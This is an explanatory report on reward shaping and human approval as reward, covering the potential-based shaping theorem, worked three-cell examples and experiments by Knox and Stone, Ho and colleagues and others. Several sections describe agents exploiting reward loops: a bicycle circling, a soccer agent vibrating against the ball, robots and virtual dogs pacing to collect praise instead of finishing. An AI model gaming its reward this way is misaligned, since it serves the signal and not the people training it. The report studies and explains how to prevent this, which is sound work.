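# Human approval as an added reward: when it preserves the optimal policy and when it changes the goal

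## How an added reward can leave the best policy unchanged or replace it

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by reward. The program, called an "agent", acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The agent might be a simulated robot or a language model. Its designer normally writes a *task reward* that defines the job, such as 1 for a goal scored or a correct answer. Many agents also receive a second reward that comes from people. A trainer may press a button for good moves, users may rate replies, or a preference model may score each answer after being trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people like. An *approval term* is any such added reward.

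Adding human approval to the task reward can help an agent find the optimal policy for the task sooner. It can also make a different policy optimal, and the agent then learns that one instead, and may learn it very well. Total reward rises in both cases, so the training numbers look good either way. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged in any environment. Their theorem covers added rewards from any source, and it explained some well-known failures of the time, including a bicycle-riding agent that rode in circles.

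### States, actions and returns

A *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. In each state the agent picks an *action*; the environment then moves to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance, and pays a reward. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions: for every state, what to do there. (The whole arrangement goes by the name of Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the route by which the agent got there.)

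A small example can illustrate most of the theory. Three cells, numbered 1 to 3, are in a row, with a goal after cell 3. The agent can step forward or back. Stepping into the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other step gives no reward.

The usual measure of how well a run goes is its *return*: the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

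return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal from cell 2 gets 0 on its first step and 10 on its second, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The return for walking straight to the goal is 8.1 from cell 1 and 10 from cell 3. An agent that paces between cells 2 and 3 forever has a return of 0.

The best policy depends on γ, as Murphy (2024) shows in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, using a grid much like this one. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the agent has no reason to approach the goal unless it is already next to it. At γ = 1 there is no penalty for delay, so a step away from the goal is as good as a step toward it, because the agent can still reach the goal later. At γ = 0.9 the shortest path is best. Murphy leaves it to the designer to choose γ, like the reward itself, to suit the behaviour the task requires.

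When outcomes depend on chance, the expected return is the average return over everything that might happen. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. An *optimal policy* earns the highest expected return from every state, and several policies may tie for optimal. Optimality depends on the reward function, so a policy that is optimal for one reward function may be poor for another. In the three cells, the *task-optimal* policy, the best one under the task reward alone, is to step forward every time.

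### Paying for progress

In a large environment where only reaching the goal is rewarded, an agent that starts by moving more or less at random may hardly ever reach it, and so has nothing to learn from. An old remedy comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, later only if it also goes near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Reinforcement learning borrowed the idea and the name. The designer adds to the task reward R a *shaping term* F that rewards signs of progress, and the agent trains on R + F. Unlike the dog's trainer, who keeps raising the standard, the designer often uses the same R + F throughout training.

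Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, set an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, which meant staying upright and getting to a goal, both at once. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle went round and round its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Their own account of this appears in Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 theorem, and they saw the trouble plainly enough: the reward function really did reward circling. For half of each lap the bicycle heads towards the goal and collects. For the other half it heads away, free of charge. (The story has drifted a little in the retelling. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic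 Motivation*, put the circles near the goal, and Parr blames a reward for keeping balance. In the original it was the free ride away from the goal that did the damage.)

The soccer agent received a reward for touching the ball, which seems sensible because a player who never touches the ball seldom scores. The agent learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, since each tiny movement broke and remade contact, and each new contact earned another reward. Murphy describes this as toggling between two states, with no attempt to win the match.

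The bicycle and soccer agents had each learned a *positive circuit*, a loop of behaviour that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. In both cases the learning algorithm worked as intended, but the rewards were wrong. Human trainers who reward every good step also create such circuits, usually without meaning to.

The three cells show how little it takes. Suppose a person watches the agent and gives approval worth 3 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step back. From cell 2, an agent that finishes collects 3 and then 13, the last step earning both the goal's 10 and the approval:

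finishing: 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7

An agent that paces between cells 2 and 3 collects 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on without end. The payments come every second step, and each is worth 0.9² = 0.81 of the one before:

pacing: 3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) = 15.8

Pacing is worth more than reaching the goal, so an agent that has learned its rewards perfectly never gets there. Even in cell 3, one step from the goal, turning back is worth 14.2 and entering the goal is worth only 13.

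With the approval lowered to 2, finishing is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 and pacing is worth 2 / 0.19 = 10.5, so the agent finishes. Pacing becomes the better choice when the approval exceeds about 2.68, so a trainer who raises the approval for the same steps from 2.6 to 2.7 ends up with an agent that never arrives.

Klassen's version of the bicycle example leaves out discounting, which makes the problem worse. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gives a total of +1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats these two steps enough times collects more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

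### The theorem and its proof

What the circling bicycle never met was a charge for going back. The theorem fixes the exact size of that charge. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. Any numbers will do, though in practice the potential is somebody's guess at how promising the state is. Then, for a move from state s to state s′ by action a, pay

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is the discounted change in potential. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states: going up earns and going down costs. Ng and colleagues proved that a shaping term of this form leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. Any policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it, and the other way round. The name for this property is *policy invariance*.

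The proof takes only a few lines. Take any run at all, good or bad, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, and add up the shaping payments with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The opening bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁), and the bracket after it contributes −γΦ(s₁). The quantity γ²Φ(s₂) likewise turns up once with each sign. Everything in the middle cancels (mathematicians say the sum "telescopes") and only the two ends remain:

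γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows. If the run ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, which makes this term zero. In both cases, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀) over the whole run.

The agent's choices cannot change its starting state s₀, so shaping shifts the return of every run from s₀ by the same amount, and the average return of every policy shifts by that amount too. The shaped Q-value of an action in state s is the original Q-value minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action does not change.

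This argument proves slightly more than the theorem, because it doesn't depend on the policy being optimal. The shift applies to every policy, so, as Klassen points out, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the whole ordering of policies by their returns stays the same. This matters because real training often stops short of the optimum.

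The three cells have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and the goal has a potential of 0. These potentials give the following added reward for each step, not counting any task reward.

| Step | Shaping payment |
|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 |
| Cell 2 to cell 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 |
| Cell 3 to cell 2 | 0.9 × 3 − 6 = −3.3 |
| Cell 3 to the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 |

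From cell 2, finishing earns a shaping reward of 2.4 and, one step later, −6, which is discounted to −5.4, for a total of −3. Pacing alternates between 2.4 and −3.3, so one lap is worth 2.4 − 2.97 = −0.57, and the discounted total over all laps is −0.57 / 0.19 = −3. Shaping therefore changes the value of both courses by exactly −3, the negative of cell 2's potential. With the task reward included, finishing is worth 6 and pacing −3, so the gap between them is 9, the same as without shaping.

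In the last row of the table, the shaping term subtracts 6 even though the agent has done what its designer hoped for. This takes back shaping reward that the agent collected on its way to the goal. The agent still receives the task reward of 10, so the step into the goal yields 4 in total. If the designer removes the subtraction because it seems harsh, the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

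### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that the potential form is necessary for policy invariance. They write that any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies unless one assumes something more about the environment. Parr likewise says that for each shaping term not of the potential form, there is some environment in which it can be exploited. The result does not imply that every other kind of added reward spoils every task.

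We can build such an environment as follows, ignoring discounting for simplicity. If F is not a difference of potentials, some pair of states must be connected by two routes along which F adds up to different totals. (If all routes between any two states gave the same total, those totals would define a potential.) Suppose the totals differ by 4, and the agent must choose between these two routes in a task whose reward favours the route with the lower F total by 1. That route is best without F, but adding F makes the other route better by 3.

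An approval of 2 per forward step is not of the potential form, but it leaves the best policy unchanged in the three cells at γ = 0.9. That result depends on those cells and that γ. At γ = 0.99, later approvals are discounted less, so an approval of 2 changes the best policy from finishing to pacing, as does any approval above about 0.21. A designer who uses the potential form doesn't need to know the environment to be safe. With any other form, someone has to calculate whether the added reward changes the best policy. That requires knowing how long the loops are, how far away the goal is and how much reward it gives, which people usually don't know when they resort to shaping.

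### Where the guarantee lapses

Even a proper potential can change the best policy if certain conditions are overlooked, and the most common problem is how tasks end. The original work considered tasks that run forever and tasks with a single final state, but later users applied the formula to tasks that can end in several ways. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 100 + 9 = 109 for entering the first ending and 900 for entering the second. The second ending has the higher shaped reward for any γ above 10/99, or roughly 0.1, so the best policy becomes choosing the wrong ending.

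The term γᴺΦ(s_N), which remains after the sum telescopes, can change which policy is best. The agent can't affect the starting potential, but its actions affect where the run ends. Grześ had earlier suggested making the last shaping reward zero, but found that this doesn't work because differences in potential between the states just before the end can cause the same problem. The potential of the final state must be zero so that the last shaping reward cancels the potential the agent has built up.

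This applies wherever a run stops, including runs that a programmer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. Multiply the potentials in the three cells by ten, to 0, 30 and 60, and stop every run from cell 2 after two steps. Finishing is worth 24 + 0.9 × (10 − 60) = −21. Stepping forward and back is worth 24 − 0.9 × 33 = −5.7, and looks better, because the run stops in cell 2 with a potential of 30 still on the books. Set that potential to zero at the cut-off and the step back costs 60. Pacing drops to −30, and finishing is ahead by 9 again. The same cell can keep its ordinary potential in any run that merely passes through it. (When a language model gives its whole answer in one step, the first move is also the last.)

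Suppose approval adds a reward of 2 for every step, in any direction, because the trainer likes to see the agent active. In a task without end, this leaves the best policy unchanged. It even has the potential form, since Müller and Kudenko note that a constant reward c matches a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), which here is −20 in every cell. In a task that ends, the same reward can change the best policy because it stops at the goal. From cell 2, finishing now returns 12.8, while pacing returns 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. To restore the balance, approval would have to add 20 instead of 2 for the step into the goal, to make up for the rewards the agent loses by finishing. Finishing would then return 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, again 9 more than pacing.

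The discount factor inside F must be the same one the agent learns with. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) state this requirement in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, while Parr remarks that practitioners sometimes skip the discount. If F is just Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a step up in potential and the step back down add rewards of equal size and opposite sign, but the agent discounts the step down more because it comes later, so the loop has a positive return. With potentials of 0, 9 and 18 in the cells, 0 at the goal and γ left out of F, pacing from cell 2 adds 9 now and −9 a step later, repeatedly, which is worth 0.9 / 0.19 = 4.7. Finishing is worth only 9 + 0.9 × (10 − 18) = 1.8, so the agent does better by pacing.

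One restriction has turned out to be unnecessary. Researchers had assumed that the potential must settle down before the agent can, which would be awkward for any potential that someone is still revising while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it may change at any time, provided each payment uses the potentials as they stood when the agent arrived in the states concerned:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

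where t and t′ are the two times of arrival. If cell 3 had a potential of 6 when the agent entered, then 6 is what it gives up on leaving, even if the trainer has meanwhile raised the figure to 10. Each potential then still appears once with each sign, and the sum telescopes as before. To demonstrate the point they went to an extreme and gave agents random potentials that never stabilised.

If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the shift is no longer the same for every action, so the best policy can change. Forbes and colleagues review earlier work on this problem. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan showed in 2003 that such "advice" works if the learner adds the potential back to its Q-values when choosing an action. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting any ordinary shaping reward into potential form. Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022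 that this method preserves the best choice for the first action of a run but can fail on later ones. They instead reduced the shaping to zero during training, which is safe because none remains at the end.

### A head start

Wiewiora's result shows from another side why potential-based shaping cannot become a goal of its own. It concerns learners that keep a table of estimated Q-values and correct them from experience. In Q-learning, the standard method of this kind, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′ computes an error,

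r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where the middle term is the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state. It then moves Q(s, a) some fraction of the way toward closing that error.

Wiewiora compares a pair of such learners. One starts with all estimates at zero, say, and receives the shaping payments. The other receives no shaping at all, but its estimate for every action in state s starts at Φ(s). Let both take their first step from cell 2 to cell 3, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6. The shaped learner is paid 2.4 and has zeros everywhere else, so its error is 2.4. The unshaped learner is paid nothing, and its error is 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4. For the step into the goal the shaped learner computes 10 − 6 = 4, and so does the other, from a reward of 10 and a starting estimate of 6. (The match at the goal depends on the goal's potential being zero, since no reward lies beyond an ending.)

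The general proof is by induction. If the two learners have made identical corrections so far, their next errors are also identical, so their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly every rule used in practice for choosing actions depends only on differences between Q-values, whether it always takes the highest or sometimes picks at random to explore. Given the same experience, the two learners therefore choose each action with the same probabilities, and their behaviour does not show which one receives the extra reward.

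A starting estimate is a guess about future reward, and once experience has corrected it, the guess no longer affects the choice of policy. No set of starting estimates could imitate an approval of 3 for every forward step, because the agent keeps receiving that reward after its estimates are correct. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence between shaping and starting estimates fails when the potential changes during learning, because a table filled in at the start cannot contain later revisions. For an agent learning alone, changing the potential affects how it explores but not its goal.

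A badly chosen potential has the same effect as setting an agent's starting estimates too low, and Wiewiora warns that an agent with such estimates may need time exponential in the size of the problem to first find the goal. Well-chosen potentials substantially reduced learning time in the experiments in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which used potentials based on distance to the goal or on the number of subgoals reached. Klassen describes one of these experiments, a grid in which an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential was minus a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

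Ng and colleagues suggested that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which is 8.1, 9 and 10 for the three cells and 0 for the goal. Every forward step then gives a total reward of zero, including the last, where an added reward of −10 cancels the 10 for reaching the goal. A step back gives −1.9 from cell 3 and −1.71 from cell 2. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because any mistake immediately gives a negative reward.

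Even with an ideal potential, an agent can learn slowly if its initial estimates are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the ideal potential on a grid of 25 by 25 cells and varied only its initial estimates. With estimates of zero, it learned quickly, though its performance took a while to steady. With estimates of 1 or of −1 everywhere, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before it can tell which is best. It may settle on a poor action it tried early if they start too low.

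## Human trainers who reward every good step

The trainer in the three-cell example, who approves each step forward and gives nothing for a step back, is hypothetical, but real trainers behave similarly. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied agents whose only reward was a trainer's approval. Most of the trainers whose feedback they could check exactly had created positive circuits, which are loops an agent can repeat for a net gain in reward.

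### Good at collecting approval, bad at the task

In these experiments, a person watches the agent and presses one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). Faster pressing means stronger feedback. Because people react late, the program spreads each press over the last few steps. It then uses a method called TAMER to learn from the presses how much approval any action in any state would get. The agent treats these predictions as its reward.

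Knox and Stone call a policy "MDP-optimal" if it earns the highest return of predicted approval. A task-optimal policy, in their experiments, reaches the goal in the fewest steps. The trainer knows the task, but the agent receives only approval, so it can earn a high return and still be useless at the task. A designer has little control over how people give approval, but can choose the discount factor and whether the task ends at the goal. Knox and Stone asked which of these choices make the MDP-optimal policy task-optimal too.

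Earlier designers had mostly chosen short-sighted agents, though nobody had pointed out the pattern. With programmed rewards, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9. With human rewards, researchers had used 0.7 and 0.75, and the original TAMER agents used 0, so they considered only the approval for their next action. One group used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so approval one second away counted only 13% as much as immediate approval.

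Knox and Stone attribute this to people's generosity. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 69.8% of feedback signals were positive, and 16 of 18 trainers gave more reward than punishment even in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was at its worst. Knox and Stone went back to the records of 46 more trainers, 27 of whom had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 to drive a simulated car. Of these, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

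Rewarding every good step is risky when the task ends at the goal, because reaching the goal also ends the approval. At γ = 1, as in the undiscounted version of the bicycle example, no finite reward for reaching the goal can outweigh a loop with a net gain. At γ = 0.99, the loop's return is finite but still large. If the loop gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, its return is about 50, so an agent one step from the goal would prefer to finish only if the trainer gave a goal reward equal to about 50 presses.

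### Nineteen trainers and a car

The first test used mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone froze the approval models of the 19 driving trainers. They had agents learn from each model at 15 discount factors between 0 and 1, for 4,000 episodes each, and scored the last 500 episodes. An episode ended at the goal or after 400 steps, so the worst possible result was 400 steps in every episode.

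At γ = 1, all 19 models led to that worst result, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents at γ = 1 often drove well at first, then quickly dropped to the worst performance. Yet with all 19 models, an agent collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 models, every discount factor that produced the worst driving also produced more approval than any discount factor that led to better driving. The other three models deviated from this pattern by 15% or less. Knox and Stone watched the agents of five trainers at γ = 1 and saw each of them going round and round, the same failure as in the bicycle example, but with people supplying the reward.

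The 19 trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0, which respond to each press at once. People might give different feedback to an agent that looks ahead, so in a second experiment, people recruited online trained a simulated robot live, and each robot's discount factor stayed fixed throughout. The robot had to find water at least 19 steps from the start in a maze of 30 cells. It recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, so its behaviour was always close to the best available under the current approval model. Training stopped after five arrivals or 300 steps.

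The robots again did worse as γ rose. Fewer reached the water five times at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0, a statistically significant difference, and the gap was larger between γ = 0 and γ = 1. After training, Knox and Stone searched the 42 approval models for positive loops (circuits) and found at least one in 35 of them. Even among trainers who punished more than they rewarded, half produced a model with such a loop.

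These trainers did adapt. Every trainer of a γ = 0 robot gave mostly reward, while most trainers at 0.99 and 1 gave mostly punishment. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly reacted to the reward key and that only punishment worked. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had received the highest ratios of reward to punishment, so a high ratio was not a sign of success.

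### Two remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to ignore future approval. Suppose the approval of 3 per forward step is the only reward in the three cells. At γ = 0.9, walking from cell 2 into the goal earns 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, while pacing back and forth earns 15.8. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the immediate rewards, 3 for going forward and 0 for going back, so it treats approval as an instruction about the current step and walks to the goal.

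The drawback is that the trainer has to get every step right. An agent of this kind learns which actions the trainer likes but not what they are for, so it cannot find a better route than the trainer's, or a new route when the old one is blocked.

The other remedy is to keep the task from ending. When the agent reaches the goal, the program puts it back at the start and approval keeps accumulating, so the agent loses no future approval by arriving. In the three-cell example, an agent that keeps walking forward now collects 3 on every step, which is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, while pacing is still worth 15.8. The trainer's general cheerfulness also stops affecting which behavior is best, because in a task without end a constant reward adds the same amount to the value of every behavior.

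Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 usable trainers. Success no longer fell as γ rose, except at γ = 1, a setting that makes little sense in a task without end. The group at γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, but its lead over the other groups with γ below 1 could have been due to chance.

The robots that gave more weight to future reward (a higher γ) had also learned more. Knox and Stone started each successfully trained robot from ten different cells off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 found the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the best path, only 9 of those 19 found another way, but their trainers had never taught a detour. At γ = 0.9, one of 14 found another way, and none did at lower values.

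This remedy requires an agent that can calculate the value of every state, which is feasible with 30 cells but not in most real tasks. Knox and Stone therefore tried a planner that searches only paths from the robot's current position, up to 40 steps ahead. The median robot took 70 steps to reach the water for the first time with the full calculation and 250 with the local planner. They again attribute this to the trainers' generosity. Unvisited cells start with a value of zero, and approval raises the visited ones above that, so the robot stays in the area it knows. The remedy was similarly limited in mountain car, where removing the ending saved about 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99, but the agents still drove badly at any discount factor above 0.9.

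A trainer could also give only punishment, which makes ending the episode as quickly as possible the best policy. To rule out this trick, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the water, so a robot that only minimises punishment will jump into the pit. Removing the episode endings helped here too. In the version with endings, the share of robots that reached the water at least ten times was higher with the weaker, local planner than with the full calculation, probably because the weaker planner was worse at finding the circuits.

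### Approval as an incentive or as a message

Experiments by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, suggest that less generous trainers would not solve the problem. The experiments examined whether people intend a reward as an incentive, which the learner will want to collect, or as a message that the last step was right.

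Ho and colleagues wrote down a learner for each meaning. The reward-maximiser is the familiar agent that seeks the highest discounted sum of feedback. The "action-signalling" learner treats feedback as evidence about the policy its teacher has in mind, written π*. It starts with some probability for each candidate policy and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(π* | feedback so far) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

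Each factor is the probability of feedback f for taking action a in state s if π* were the target. In the version Ho and colleagues built, this is 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) when π* prescribes a and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) when it does not, with f between −1 and 1. After praise of f = 0.5, the odds that the step was right therefore rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. No reaction means f = 0, which leaves the odds unchanged. After ten rounds of praise for the same step, this learner assigns a very high probability to the step being right, but it has no incentive to go back and repeat it.

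If the task is a single choice, such as pressing one of several levers, the two learners behave alike. They can behave differently when the task lets the learner go in a circle, so Ho and colleagues designed a task that does. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid of tiles and must reach a house in the top right corner. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. After each step, the teacher sets a slider that runs from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

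In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 steps, each taken by a different dog, that together covered every possible move. Six of these moves form a lap: up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left onto the path. Four of them are correct, counting the one that leaves the garden, and two are wrong. A teacher who praises each correct step (+0.5) and scolds each wrong one (−0.5) gives a total reward of 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 for a lap that ends where it began. The participants gave an average of 1.20 for the same lap.

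Ho and colleagues also asked participants which sequences of treatment a dog would like. Judging by their own answers, 36 of the 39 participants had set up at least one loop that a dog would find worth repeating. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an early account of the experiment, reports that only one person gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximiser.

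Their feedback averaged −0.03, which is close to zero. A loop can therefore yield positive total reward even if the trainer isn't generous, as long as it contains more good steps than bad ones or the trainer punishes the bad ones too lightly. About two fifths of the teachers (16 of 39) rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, so their dogs could have kept collecting reward by walking back and forth. Removing the task's ending would not fully fix this, because equal reward in both directions gives a reward-maximiser no reason to go forward.

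A biscuit seems more like an incentive than praise does, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, half of whom could give only physical feedback and half only verbal. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

People reduce their praise once the dog knows the way, but they do it slowly. In the second set of experiments, each person taught a single dog, whose improvement Ho and colleagues had scripted in advance. After two perfect days, 37 teachers still gave the dog an average reward of 0.67 for walking the six-step lap. In a longer version with 41 teachers, the average fell to 0.19 after seven perfect days, too small to distinguish from zero. Even then, the teachers were still rewarding the correct steps before the final one.

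In the third set of experiments, people trained programs that actually learned. Each of the three versions had 180 people and a different learner: a dog that sometimes moved at random, a dog that never did, or a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without treading mud into a white carpet. One of six programs controlled the dog or boy; two of the six were action-signalling and four were reward-maximising. Simulations showed that the task was teachable, since all six programs reached the goal when a teacher rewarded arrival highly and punished wrong turns.

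The human teachers kept every kind of learner on the path, but they reliably taught the whole task only to the action-signalling learners. The reward-maximisers walked up and down the path collecting praise and often never entered the house. Reward-maximisers that planned ahead with a map of the grid did worse in all three versions than those that learned by trial and error. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that the weaker trial-and-error programs got stuck in habits that happened to include the house, which matches what Knox and Stone saw at the pit.

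Although the teachers could see all this happening, they did not cut their praise for intermediate steps any more for the reward-maximisers than for the others. In the first version, they gave the map-using programs slightly more of this praise.

The loops alone are weak evidence that people mean approval as a message, because experts who intend an incentive also create them by accident, as the bicycle experiment showed. The third set is stronger evidence, since a person who meant treats as an incentive would presumably stop giving them to a dog for walking in circles. But Ho and colleagues rule out only a pure incentive, and they expect that people often mix the two meanings. They also left open whether real dogs and children exploit such loops. The teacher's intention makes no difference to a designer who adds up approval as if it were reward, because the feedback contains the loops either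 way.

### The same step, praised and punished

So far, this report has treated approval as a fixed function of the state and the action, which a program can learn once and then maximise. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that approval depends on the learner's recent behaviour. In their experiment, people taught a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds the dog behaved badly (straight through the green), tolerably (a detour) or well (the shortest permitted route). In the third round every dog took the detour. On average, people approved of the first step of that detour when it improved on bad behaviour (9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50), but disapproved of the same step when the dog had already been tolerable (−18.3) or good (−10.8).

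MacGlashan and colleagues compare this kind of feedback to an *advantage*, the amount by which an action beats the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the state under the learner's present policy. Suppose the agent in the three cells, with a task reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, turns back half the time in cell 2 and otherwise goes forward. Cell 2 is then worth 7.6 and a step forward is worth 9, so the step has an advantage of 1.4. Once the agent stops turning back, cell 2 is also worth 9 and the advantage falls to 0, so praise that follows the advantage fades by itself as the agent learns.

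Advantage feedback also gives an agent no reward, on average, for carrying on as before, because in any state the advantages of the available actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them, add up to zero. A convergence proof in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) relies on this fact. The danger comes from storing the feedback. If a program records the praise that a poorly trained dog earned for the detour and keeps giving it after the dog has improved, the program is rewarding a step that the trainer now dislikes.

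COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, keeps no such record and does not try to predict future approval. It raises or lowers the probability of recent actions in proportion to the feedback. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the simpler ones and tended to forget. In one test, the trainer taught the TAMER robot to stay put near a ball with many quick rewards, and later rewarded it once more for staying. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted approval for staying below that for driving forward, and the robot drove off. This was a demonstration with one expert trainer, so it provides little evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

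Real feedback only roughly matches an advantage. The tolerable dog was behaving as it always had, so the formula gives it 0, but people gave it −18.3. The scripted dog in the study by Ho and colleagues still received praise after a week of perfect days, when the praise should have fallen to 0.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out how much such errors matter when the advantage is measured against a perfect policy. In every state, the best action has an advantage of exactly 0 and every other action has a negative one. If an agent mistakes this advantage for a reward, the highest total it can get is 0, and it gets that by acting optimally, whatever the discount factor. (The ideal potential produced the same rewards in the three cells, 0 for each step forward and −1.71 or −1.9 for a step back.) If the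 advantage is only estimated and the best action in some state comes out above or below 0, the optimal policy may change, and the damage depends on how much reward the agent can collect by going in loops. Suppose the estimate for the three cells is too high by 2 everywhere. From cell 2, finishing then gives 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, while pacing back and forth gives 2 and 0.1 in turn, for a discounted total of 11.

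### Partial credit that worked

People's habit of rewarding progress can also help an agent learn. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A preference model learned to score each moment so that people were more likely to pick the clip with the higher total. The agent maximised those scores, so human approval was again its only reward.

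One of the games was Enduro, a car race where the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that starts with random moves hardly ever passes another car, so A3C, the standard learning algorithm of the time, learned very little from the game's own score. Simulated labellers, which always chose the clip with the higher score, did not help much either. Human labellers favoured any progress towards passing a car, and an agent trained on 5,500 of their comparisons played better than A3C trained on the real score and about as well as DQN, another algorithm. Human labels may have this advantage only for learners that explore badly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) lists an Enduro score of 0 for A3C with preferences, evidently the simulated ones, and 1,400 to 1,600 for DQN with a similar number of labels.

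The human result comes from a single run, and in most of the other games human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Still, people rewarded partial progress in this game, as they did in the maze and on the garden path, and this time the agent did not settle into a loop.

Much of the difference probably comes from how people gave their approval. A trainer with two keys can reward a step forward and give no feedback on a step back. Someone comparing two clips has to choose, and will prefer the one where the car is catching up to the one where it is falling behind, so the model learns a low score for falling behind. That score penalizes going back, but the penalty is not guaranteed to equal the one the theorem requires.

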